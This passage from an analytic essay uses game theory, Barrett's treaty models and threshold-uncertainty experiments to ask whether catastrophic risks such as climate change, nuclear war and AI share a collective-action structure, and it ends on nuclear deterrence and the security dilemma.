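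The numbers also rest on different kinds of reasoning. Asteroids have hit the Earth many times, so astronomers can estimate the risk of another strike from how often they have hit before. The figure of 5.3 billion famine victims comes from a model of what would follow if a certain war put a certain amount of soot into the stratosphere, and it doesn't account for how likely such a war is. Ord's 10 per cent for AI is a judgement based on arguments and a sense of what experts think.

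To turn the famine model into a probability of extinction, one would have to multiply several numbers:

P(extinction) = P(large war) × P(severe winter, given the war) × P(extinction, given the winter)

If these are 10, 50 and 1 per cent, multiplying them gives 0.05 per cent, close to the superforecasters' figure. Someone who puts the last number at 10 per cent gets 0.5 per cent, close to the specialists' figure. The two could agree completely about soot and crops and still differ tenfold, because no model predicts how a few million survivors would fare. With AI, nearly every number in such a calculation would be this uncertain, which helps to explain why the estimates vary so widely.

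Kemp considers precise figures like Ord's largely baseless, since even the best forecasters do poorly more than a year ahead. He is right that nobody should treat 0.1 per cent as a measurement. But a government that spends more on one danger than another has already compared them, and a rough figure at least lets others see and dispute that comparison.

Comparisons within one group are probably more reliable than comparisons between groups, because the same people answered with the same definitions. Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that each danger would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave 4 per cent for nuclear war and about 2 per cent for AI, although they rated AI as the more likely cause of extinction. The specialists gave 8 per cent for nuclear war and 12 per cent for AI. So, at least for the superforecasters, which danger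 is worse depends on whether "ruin" means losing a tenth of humanity or all of it.

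## What it means for dangers to share a structure

Two dangers can arise in the same way even if they do very different amounts of harm. According to premise 2, each of the dangers arises from choices that are sensible individually but disastrous in combination. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this idea precise. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of choices. The payoffs represent whatever the players care about, selfish or not.

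### Three games for two players

In the tables below, each player can cooperate or defect, and the numbers are your own payoffs. The other player faces the same numbers.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| You defect | 4 | 2 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gets you 4 instead of 3. If the other defects, it gets you 2 instead of 1. So both players defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, studied the game in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Promises don't help, because each player gains by breaking a promise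 even if they are sure the other will keep theirs. The players need enforcement, and a penalty of 1.5 for each defection would be enough here.

| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4 | 1 |
| You defect | 3 | 3 |

Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, neither gains by leaving, so joint cooperation is an equilibrium. Joint defection is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. If a share of the stag is worth one and a half times as much as a hare, a hunter should choose the stag only if he thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to join him. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes this as a tension between risk and mutual benefit, which raises the question of trust. To cooperate, the hunters may need only good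 information about each other's intentions.

| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and cooperating means swerving. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. In both equilibria, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. *Social Dilemmas* gives the example of parents who must provide refreshments for a school party. Each hopes somebody else will do it, but would rather bring everything than have no party. The danger is that both players hold out, each expecting the other to yield. They need some way to avoid this, such as a rule about whose turn it is to yield.

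Harari's example of killer robots shows why it matters whether states are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The governments in his example say they don't want such weapons but can't trust their rivals. If that is true, they are in a stag hunt, and inspectors who could prove that nobody was building the weapons would solve the problem. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each government would still have a reason to build the weapons after seeing that proof, because it could get ahead of its rivals.

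### From two players to a hundred

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, extends the prisoner's dilemma to many countries. In the simplest version of his model, each of N countries can pay a cost of 1 to act, and every act gives every country a benefit b. This is the same situation as the earlier example of ten countries cutting emissions, except that b is now what one country gets from one act, not the total for all of them. If z other countries act, a country receives:

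- b(z + 1) − 1 if it acts too
- bz if it does not

The difference is b − 1, however many others act. The earlier condition for a collective action problem becomes b < 1 < bN.

With 100 countries and a benefit of 0.05, each country receives 100 × 0.05 − 1 = 4 if all act and 0 if none does. A lone defector receives 99 × 0.05 = 4.95, which is more than 4, so universal action is not an equilibrium.

Barrett then works out what a voluntary treaty could achieve if every member kept its word. Members decide jointly whether to act, while outsiders decide separately and never act. With 20 members, each would pay 1 and get back exactly 1, so they would have no reason to act. With 21, each member gains 0.05 by acting. If one of the 21 left, the rest would stop acting and the leaver would lose its 0.05, so nobody leaves. But an outsider receives 1.05 without paying, and would gain only 0.10 as the 22nd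 member, so the treaty stops at 21. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, in which each country would rather leave joining to others but would join if the treaty were one member short. All 100 countries together gain 84, out of a possible 400.

When action is more valuable, fewer countries join the treaty. If b is 0.5, universal action would give each country a gain of 49, but only three countries join and the world gets 3 per cent of the possible gain. If b is 0.0101, all 100 join, but each gains only 0.01. Barrett concludes that a voluntary treaty can bring in every country only when there is little to gain from it. His model leaves out a lot, most obviously the differences between countries. Still, it gives a reason not to move too quickly from premise 4, that the world needs cooperation, to the hope that states will cooperate.

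Punishing defectors is also harder in a large group. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett gives the example of the Great Lakes, which the United States and Canada share. If one country breaks an agreement to keep them clean, the other can start polluting again, and the threat is believable because it wouldn't want to clean up alone. If one of 100 countries defects, the other 99 would have to give up a great deal to punish it. Other governments went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, even after the United States refused to ratify it. In the model, the difficulty remains even if the game repeats forever. If countries can renegotiate when the time comes to punish, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation is again 21.

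Countries that share a problem are not always in a prisoner's dilemma. One can find out which game they face by asking whether a country would act if no other did, and whether it would act if all the others did.

| Would act if no other did | Would act if all others did | Game |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Prisoner's dilemma, if all prefer universal action |
| No | Yes | Coordination game, such as the stag hunt |
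| Yes | No | Chicken |
| Yes | Yes | No dilemma, since every country acts |

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use these conditions to study treaties whose members put tariffs on outsiders. If outsiders can't retaliate, the tariffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into any of the other games, depending on how much countries gain from trade. If outsiders can retaliate, tariffs can at best produce a coordination game, in which countries may still settle on the bad equilibrium. A threshold for catastrophe can also change the answers. So the same danger doesn't always produce the same game, and institutions can sometimes replace the game with an easier one.

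### Whose effort counts

In the model of 100 countries, every act adds equally to the result. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some public goods depend on the smallest contribution (the "weakest link") and others on the largest (the "best shot"). Barrett developed this idea into five types of public good in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

| Type | The result depends on | Example | Who must cooperate | Who can spoil the result |
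|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | the best effort anyone makes | deflecting an asteroid | one capable country or group | only the capable countries, if all of them hold back |
| Weakest link | the smallest effort | eradicating smallpox | every country where the disease could survive | any one of those countries |
| Aggregate effort | the sum of all efforts | protecting the ozone layer | enough countries to cover most of the total | large contributors |
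| Mutual restraint | countries not doing something | banning nuclear tests | every country able to do it | any country able to do it |
| Coordination | countries doing the same thing | common technical standards | enough countries to make the standard useful | hardly anyone, once the standard is established |

The type therefore determines how many countries have to cooperate. Anomaly (2009) points out in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, that Monaco's emissions hardly affect the climate, but an outbreak of polio there would ruin an eradication campaign. Many real cases lie between the types. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two types as extremes. Between them are "weaker link" cases, where small contributions matter more than others, and "better shot" cases, where large ones do, though those contributions don't settle the result alone.

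Asteroid defence needs the least cooperation. If the country with most to lose would gain more from deflecting an asteroid than the mission costs, it has reason to pay for the whole mission even if nobody helps. If no single country gains enough but the combined benefit exceeds the cost, several must share the cost, as European countries did to build CERN, their particle physics laboratory. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which free riding was most common with best-shot goods and least common with weakest-link ones. Free riding may do no harm in an asteroid mission, since one effort is enough. It becomes dangerous when several countries could do the job and each waits for another, as in the game of chicken.

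Eradicating smallpox required action by far more countries. It was a coordination game because once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same so that it could stop vaccinating. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett cites estimates that international assistance of $98 million saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, a return of 459 to 1. The United States alone saved $150 million a year, so it could have paid for all the assistance and recovered the money within months.

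Yet the campaign nearly failed. Some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease, and rich ones gave little beyond what the World Health Assembly, the World Health Organization's governing body, required. A pause in Sudan's civil war may also have been essential. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that theory predicted no free riding in funding the assistance either, but raising the money proved difficult. Countries need the means to cooperate even when their incentives favor it.

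Weakest-link problems also become harder as more countries take part. In a game devised by John Van Huyck and colleagues, which *The Corona-Pandemic* applies to controlling a virus, each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7. If everyone picks 7, each earns 130. A player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 earns only 10, but picking 1 always earns 70. Suppose that players choose only between 7 and 1, and that each of your 99 partners is 99 per cent likely to pick 7. The chance that all of them do is only 37 per cent, so you would do better on average to pick 1. Nobody in this game wants to free ride, but small doubts about each of the others add up as the group grows.

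Common standards need little enforcement, because nobody gains by abandoning one alone. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929 and Sweden in 1967, both to reduce accidents with traffic from neighbouring countries. Pilots and air traffic controllers need an agreed language, and any pilot who ignored it would be in danger. A bad standard can persist for the same reason, and the QWERTY keyboard layout may be an example.

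All five types assume that countries want the good in question. Anomaly objects that Barrett stretches the idea too far when he counts bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. It is unclear how many people have an informed opinion about these practices, or any opinion at all, and Barrett falls back on a moral view of what is good for the public. Harari's fear of genetically engineered babies raises a related problem. A government that wants enhanced citizens disagrees with the others rather than being caught in a trap it would like to escape, so better enforcement would only help one side impose its view.

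### What payoff tables leave out

A payoff table describes a single round, but states deal with one another for decades and can retaliate later against a defection. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, recommended lengthening "the shadow of the future", or making later rounds count for more. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 at once. If the other player then defects for ever, the first loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if the players expect more than one further round on average. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the threat of a later race also gives AI developers a reason to hold back now.

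However, cooperation over a long game requires governments to keep their policies. Grey and Segerie note that a 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, but that the requirement disappeared after a change of administration. A payoff table that lists "the United States" as one player doesn't show that its policies can change in this way.

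Irreversible harm weakens the benefits of repetition. A threat to retaliate in the next round is empty if the first defection could leave nobody to carry it out. States also lose the chance to learn from their mistakes. Campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed, but the world could try again with a different disease, and it eradicated smallpox. If a failure would cause human extinction, precautions have to work the first time, and past success with repeated, recoverable problems is a poor guide.

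Inequality can make cooperation easier or harder. A country with a very large stake may act alone, or pay others to join. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to compensate developing countries for the extra costs of complying, which helped persuade them to join. But without compensation, cooperation may leave some countries worse off, giving them good reason to refuse.

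Power matters as well as cost, because a few states and companies make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that calling safety a shared responsibility must not make those few less accountable. A model with 100 identical countries leaves out these differences in power, so it would imply that all of them should contribute equally.

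Future generations are harder still to include, because they cannot bargain with present countries or compensate them. Suppose that each act sets the country that takes it back by 1 and gives each of the 100 present countries only 0.005, but gives people born later benefits worth 10. If every country acts, each present country loses 0.5. They would all prefer that no country act, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and have no agreement they would want to enforce. If a danger falls mainly on later generations, premise 2 may therefore be false even though the danger is real. States would then need to care more about people not yet born, and a better treaty among selfish governments would not be enough.

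### Weak and strong similarity

The claim that the dangers share a structure can be weak or strong. Weak similarity means that they are all collective action problems. Strong similarity means that they are the same game, so a remedy that works for one should work for the others. Premise 2 is only a claim of weak similarity, but anyone who proposes to control AI as states have controlled nuclear weapons, or to protect the climate as they protected the ozone layer, relies on strong similarity.

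To establish weak similarity, one must show that each of the main actors does what suits it, given what it expects of the others, and that all of them would prefer a different joint result. Grey and Segerie describe AI safety this way. They say each developer benefits when others spend on safety but would like those others to bear the cost. If they are right, appealing to each company's conscience is unlikely to be enough, but their claim does not show whether developers need penalties, inspections or only a common standard.

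Establishing strong similarity requires much more evidence. One has to know how efforts combine, who can spoil the result, whether actors can observe one another, and what each would do if the others acted or failed to. Governments' actions are better evidence of what they would do than their statements, since a government that plans to defect has an incentive to claim that it would cooperate if it could trust the others to do the same.

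The inference can easily fail because two problems of the same type can have very different payoffs, as the ozone and climate treaties show. Solving either problem depends on aggregate effort, and delegates at a meeting on the Montreal Protocol suggested it as a model for Kyoto. But according to Barrett, the benefits of banning ozone-destroying chemicals so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, whereas Kyoto had no such deterrent. Anomaly adds that there were cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals but not for fossil fuels.

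Researchers also borrow theories from more distant fields. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the theory of environmental treaties to infectious disease, because both problems cross borders and no international body can enforce agreements on them. Those similarities are a good reason to try the theory, but they don't establish that countries face the same incentives in both cases. With smallpox, the last country wanted to complete the eradication, while in the model of 100 countries the last one would rather free ride.

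AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies how AI may develop, made an early attempt to apply the five types to AI. It considered "friendly AI", meaning superintelligence that is safe and benefits everyone, and assumed that governments would lead its development. It found that this one good involves two types. Working out how to control such a system is a single best effort, since one successful solution could serve everybody. But preventing a race, or keeping one country from capturing the benefits, requires mutual restraint. As an example for the second task, it used the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which it attributed partly to a common understanding of how terrible nuclear war would be.

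The exercise is useful mainly because it divides each danger into tasks. Barrett's examples divide the nuclear danger this way, treating securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link problem and refraining from using the weapons as a problem of mutual restraint. No single type fits "the nuclear danger" or "the AI danger", so claims of strong similarity make more sense for particular tasks than for whole dangers.

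The classification of AI is less certain than that of asteroid defence. A mission that deflects an asteroid protects every country at once, but a method for controlling AI protects people only if developers use it. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, getting everyone to use the method would be a weakest-link problem, even if discovering it took only one good laboratory. A government may also hesitate to share the method with rivals because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety research also makes AI more capable. The case for mutual restraint depends on what governments want. A government that expects to win the race and keep the benefits may prefer this to restraint by all, and a better understanding of the technology's power could make it race harder.

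## When fear of a common catastrophe produces cooperation

In Barrett's model of 100 countries, damage grows steadily with each cut that a country fails to make. Some of the feared dangers may instead have a threshold beyond which catastrophe follows. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, found that a known threshold can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but that uncertainty about where the threshold lies usually turns it back into a prisoner's dilemma. This result bears directly on premise 5 because it distinguishes having a reason to cooperate from being able to.

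### How much one country's choice matters

Suppose again that acting costs a country 1, and that each act gives each of the 100 countries a benefit b of 0.05. Now add a catastrophe that costs every country X = 10 unless all 100 act. If the other 99 act, the last country decides the outcome. By acting it gains b and avoids losing X, so it acts if

b + X ≥ 1

The left side is 10.05, so no country wants to leave once all have joined. No country acting is also an equilibrium, because a country that acts alone gives up 1, gets back 0.05 and still suffers the catastrophe. This is much like the stag hunt. A treaty only has to assure each country that the others will act, and the catastrophe is the penalty for defecting.

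Suppose instead that scientists can't say exactly how many acts are needed, only that the number is one of w equally likely values, of which 100 is the highest. If w is 10, the number could be anything from 91 to 100. When the other 99 countries act, one more act prevents the catastrophe only if the number turns out to be exactly 100. The probability of that is 1/w, so the act is worth X/w on average, and the condition becomes

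b + X/w ≥ 1

| Acts needed for safety | What acting is worth to one country | Its payoff if all act | Its payoff if it alone defects | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0.05 | 4 | 4.95 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Exactly 100 | 10.05 | 4 | −5.05 | Coordination game |
| 91 to 100 (w = 10) | 1.05 | 4 | 3.95 | Coordination game |
| 51 to 100 (w = 50) | 0.25 | 4 | 4.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |

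Cooperation barely survives at w = 10 and fails at w = 50. The threshold is X/(1 − b), or about 10.5. In the last row, a country always does better by defecting, so they all defect and each loses 10. The catastrophe is as bad as before, and every government knows it, but one country's action now changes its probability by only 2 percentage points.

Uncertainty about the damage has a much weaker effect. If everyone knows that 100 acts are needed, but X could equally well be 5 or 15, the last country still decides whether the whole loss happens, and the average loss is still 10, so its choice is the same. Barrett assumes that governments care only about average results. A cautious government would be even keener to act. Doubts about the damage matter if they lower the average, for instance because many governments suspect that X is close to zero.

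A known threshold does not guarantee cooperation either, because the catastrophe must be bad enough compared with the cost of avoiding it. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must together make 600 units of cuts, and each further cut costs more than the last. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50. But a country will do its share only if it would otherwise lose at least about 421, because it would rather accept a smaller loss than pay for the cuts.

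Someone who believes premise 1 could use the same formula to defend premise 5. At w = 50, raising X from 10 to 47.5 restores cooperation, and human extinction is surely worse than any loss in these examples. The economist Martin Weitzman has argued that the expected harm from extreme climate change could be infinite. Barrett accepts that, on Weitzman's assumptions, every country would want to put its economy on a war footing whatever the others did. But those assumptions imply that people would give up anything to reduce the risk of disaster slightly, and the economist Kenneth Arrow has pointed out that people don't behave like that. An extinction risk would make cooperation easier if governments weighed it fully, but the formula depends on the loss as governments see it, which may be much smaller than the loss to humanity.

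### Laboratory games with a known target

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game on which most later experiments build. In each game, six students received €40 each. Without talking to one another, they each paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

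A player who pays €2 in every round ends up with €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player can expect €4 on average at the highest risk (90 per cent), €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest (10 per cent). Paying therefore makes good sense only at the highest risk. Half of the ten groups reached the target there, and groups generally failed at the two lower risks. Failure at the lowest risk is easy to explain, since success would have left the players poorer. The failures at the highest risk are harder to explain, and Barrett attributes them mainly to the ban on communication.

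In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) had 240 students play for the same target, with a 50 per cent chance of losing everything if they missed it. A computer made the first three payments. In some groups it took €2 a round from everybody. In others it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left three poor players with €28 each and three rich ones with €40 each. In half of the groups, players could announce twice during the game what they planned to pay, but these pledges were not binding.

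| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, even the rise from two to six could be chance, but the players' behaviour within the groups supports a real effect. In the unequal groups that failed, rich players paid €12.83 on average over the whole game and poor ones €18.17. In those that succeeded, the rich compensated for their head start and began early, paying €3.17 in the first free round compared with €2.06 in the failing groups. The poor had little reason to accept equal payments from then on, because paying €2 a round would have left them with €14, exactly what they could expect if nobody paid. After the game, 90 per cent of the poor players but only 62 per cent of the rich ones agreed that the rich should pay more, so facing the same danger had not settled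 who should pay to avoid it.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped cooperative players keep going when their group had fallen behind, but did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

### When players don't know the target

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about a tipping point makes cooperation fail, with 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each for a common project. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but everyone lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. The threshold averaged 150 chips, so cheap chips alone could never be enough. The condition for buying expensive chips is 0.05 + 15/w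 ≥ 1, where w is the width of the range of possible thresholds, so cooperation should hold up to a width of about 15.8 and fail beyond it.

Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution. The instructions didn't mention the climate. Barrett and Dannenberg had already published the results for the narrowest and widest conditions in 2012.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups that were certain to be safe | Average group contribution | Players who kept their pledge |
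|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

The fall from eight groups to four could be chance, and the six groups in the second row that didn't reach 155 still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The change between the second row and the third is much harder to attribute to chance. The range widened by only ten chips and the average threshold stayed the same, but contributions fell by about a quarter, and no group reached even the 140 chips needed for any chance of escaping.

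The players' proposals show that they understood the danger. As the range widened, the average proposal for the group rose from 152 chips to 166, while actual contributions fell by half. In the questionnaires, players facing a wide range said they had chosen their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. Governments that announce ambitious climate targets and then miss them may be doing something similar, although the experiment can't show this.

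An uncertain threshold still seems better for cooperation than none. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) cite an earlier experiment in which players cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced only gradual damage. So fear of a catastrophe can increase cooperation, but not always enough to prevent the catastrophe.

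One recent experiment looks like a counterexample. In *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025), 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, players divided 20 units between a private account and a group account, where the units grew by 60 per cent. In most versions with disasters, each round had a 40 per cent chance of a check on whether the group had put in at least 60 units, and a group that had not lost everything it had earned so far. Contributions were 27 per cent higher than in groups that faced no disasters. Players gave more when the threshold could be anything from 50 to 70 units than when they knew it was 60, and contributions moved towards the safe end of the range.

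The result fits the theory better than it first appears. A player who gives one more unit gets 0.4 of it back, for a net cost of 0.6. If the group is within the range, that unit lowers the chance of losing everything in that round by about 1.9 percentage points (40 per cent divided by 21 possible thresholds). The expected benefit exceeds the net cost once the player has about 32 units to lose, and players usually have that much by the second round. The range was therefore narrow relative to what was at stake, much like the row for 145 to 155 chips above.

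A disaster in this game, unlike an existential catastrophe, allowed recovery. A failed check wiped out a group's savings, but play continued, and contributions rose sharply from the second round after a failure. Before the first check, Swedish players gave significantly more than players who faced no disasters, but Filipino players did not. Groups that narrowly missed the threshold cut their contributions in the next round.

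### Early warnings

If uncertainty about the threshold prevents cooperation, better science might make it possible. Researchers look for early warning signals, measurable changes that suggest a system is close to a threshold. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Barrett notes that this method can miss real thresholds and predict others that don't exist. It also works only near the threshold, when there may be little time left and stopping quickly would cost far more.

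Hurlstone and his co-authors tested whether a warning partway through a game can revive cooperation. Their 240 players, in groups of six, each started with $40 and paid $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total payments fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, a surprise announcement narrowed the range for some of these groups, either to $84–156 or to $108–132.

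The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the vaguer one didn't. The average chance of avoiding the catastrophe was 90 per cent with a known threshold, 42 per cent with an uncertain one, 61 per cent after the precise warning and 38 per cent after the vaguer one. The gain from 42 to 61 per cent was not statistically significant, because there were only ten groups in each condition. Most groups with the precise warning aimed for the middle of the range, which left them with a substantial risk. Only two of the ten paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although this would have cost each player just $2 more than an equal share of $120.

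Uncertainty did less damage here than in the chip experiment, where almost no group facing the widest range had any chance of escape. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, had earlier found much the same as Hurlstone's team. All their groups succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty generally did harm. Players in these longer games can watch one another and adjust, which may help. The difference is also partly due to where the ranges started. In the Hurlstone game the range started at zero, so every dollar contributed improved a group's chances, whereas a group facing a range of 100 to 200 chips had to contribute 100 before its chances improved at all.

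A warning may also show that the threshold is closer than anyone thought, and a precise threshold helps less when avoiding it requires larger contributions. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people online, put them in groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens. Every group succeeded when the players knew that they needed to contribute 100 of their 200 tokens, but only 64 per cent succeeded when they knew that they needed 150. Success at that level left each player with an average of 10 tokens, compared with 4 if nobody had contributed, so there was less to gain from trusting the others.

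Other groups in this experiment began with a range of 50 to 150 tokens and learned halfway through that the range was really 145 to 155. All of them collected at least 100 tokens, but only 36 per cent collected 150, which was not reliably higher than the 28 per cent among groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. The players responded to the warning, but by then they had only five rounds left and a limit on what they could contribute in each.

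### From groups of students to states

These percentages should not be read as forecasts for treaties. Hurlstone and his colleagues admit that matching the sums in a game to countries' real costs, or saying how many tokens correspond to half a degree of warming, is extremely difficult. The players are mostly students risking a few tens of euros that are not their own. Unlike governments, they don't have to satisfy voters, industries or a finance ministry.

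Some of the differences suggest that states should do better than the players in these games. States can sign treaties, inspect one another and link an agreement to trade, and they know who has broken a promise. A few large countries account for most emissions and most advanced weapons, so the number that must trust one another may be closer to ten than to 200. Other differences suggest that states should do worse. In most of these games the loss comes at once, is the same for everyone and follows from rules that nobody disputes. Tavoni and colleagues warn that much of the harm from climate change will come gradually, which encourages free riding, and will hit some countries much harder than others. Unlike a player, a government can also tell its voters that the threshold doesn't exist.

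The comparisons between versions of a game are more trustworthy than the success rates. The same kind of people, playing for the same money, cooperated when they knew the threshold well but mostly did not when they were unsure of it. The change came roughly where Barrett's theory had predicted. The explanation does not depend on the players being students, only on each actor comparing its own cost with its effect on the outcome, which governments often do.

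Barrett and Dannenberg apply the theory to the polar ice sheets, for which earlier research suggested a threshold somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. On their model, countries might all agree that 350 would be the right limit and still let the concentration rise past 550. The concentration is already inside that range, at one and a half times its preindustrial level. The 2°C limit does not remove the uncertainty, because governments chose it and nobody has found a threshold at exactly that temperature. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that talk of tipping points mixes up such policy benchmarks with properties of the climate itself, and that deep uncertainty makes tipping points a poor basis for setting goals. The range may be wider still for AI, since researchers don't agree on what level of capability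 would be dangerous.

For premise 5, this means that governments need to agree on more than the size of a danger. When progress is slow, campaigners often stress how terrible the catastrophe would be. That can work if governments have been underestimating it, because it raises X. But if governments already accept that the danger is grave and hold back because their own contribution seems to make no difference, describing the catastrophe more vividly will not help much. Uncertainty can even widen the gap between what countries want and what they do. A cautious group would aim for the safe end of the range, which requires larger contributions, while each member has less reason to contribute its share.

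Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine could solve the problem by setting off a catastrophe as soon as greenhouse gases reach a specified level. The serious alternative is for countries to attach their own penalties to a limit that everyone can observe, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade restrictions. In the example with w = 50, a country gains 0.75 by leaving when all the others act. A penalty slightly above 0.75 would keep it in if the other 99 were willing to impose it.

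## Nuclear war: mutual deterrence and its long-run risk

States have trouble attaching a penalty to a climate agreement, but nuclear deterrence has a built-in penalty. A government that attacks another nuclear power can expect to lose its own cities within hours, whether or not it has signed a treaty. The main difference from free riding is that starting a nuclear war leaves a state far worse off instead of better off, so each side has its own reason to refrain. The danger comes from crises, errors and brinkmanship, in which a leader deliberately raises the risk of a shared disaster to make an opponent back down.

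### Second-strike forces and the fear of attack

MAD depends on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and could then retaliate. Countries hide them in submarines, move them around on lorries or bury them in hardened silos. Suppose a country has N warheads, a surprise attack destroys a fraction k of them, and the attacker's missile defences stop a fraction d of those launched in reply. The number that reach their targets is

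N × (1 − k) × (1 − d)

The United States and Russia each have about 1,700 warheads deployed on long-range missiles and bombers, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of one side's warheads and the attacker's defences stopped half of the rest, about 42 would still land, enough to devastate the attacker's largest cities. If the figures were 99 and 90 per cent, only about two would land. Mutually assured destruction would then be close to failing, since a state with truly effective missile defences could strike first without fear of retaliation, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out.

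Vulnerable weapons are also dangerous when neither side wants a war. Suppose a country loses 100 if the other side strikes first, L if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither strikes. A government that thinks the other side will attack with probability p loses 100p on average by waiting and L by striking, so it has a reason to strike if

p > L/100

If most of the other side's weapons would survive a first strike, L might be 95, and the government would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming before striking. If a first strike would destroy most of them, L might be 30, and a suspicion of just over 30 per cent would be enough. The other government can make the same calculation, so each has another reason to be afraid. This is a stag hunt in which both sides prefer peace and would attack only out of fear. Secure second-strike forces help because they reduce how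 much the two sides need to trust each other.

### The security dilemma

A country that arms only to defend itself can still look threatening to others. If they arm in response, the first country feels less safe and arms further, and all of them may end up poorer and in more danger even though none planned to attack. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. This part of the nuclear danger fits premise 2 best.

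At Reykjavik in October 1986, the American president Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons altogether. The talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's proposed missile shield, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. Reagan saw the shield as protection, but a shield can look to the other side like preparation for a first strike, because it works best against retaliation already weakened by such a strike.

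A country with a smaller arsenal has more to fear from a missile shield. If it has 600 warheads, the attack that left 42 warheads in the earlier example would leave only 15. China, which has a little over 600, can present its build-up as a response to Golden Dome, the planned American shield, and the United States can present the shield as a response to the build-up.

Inspections, weapons that are hard to destroy and limits on defences could reassure two nuclear rivals if both want only safety, but reassurance will not be enough if either wants superiority. The board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists believes that leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing increasingly think in terms of superiority. Outsiders find this hard to check, because a warhead looks the same whether its owner wants safety or superiority.

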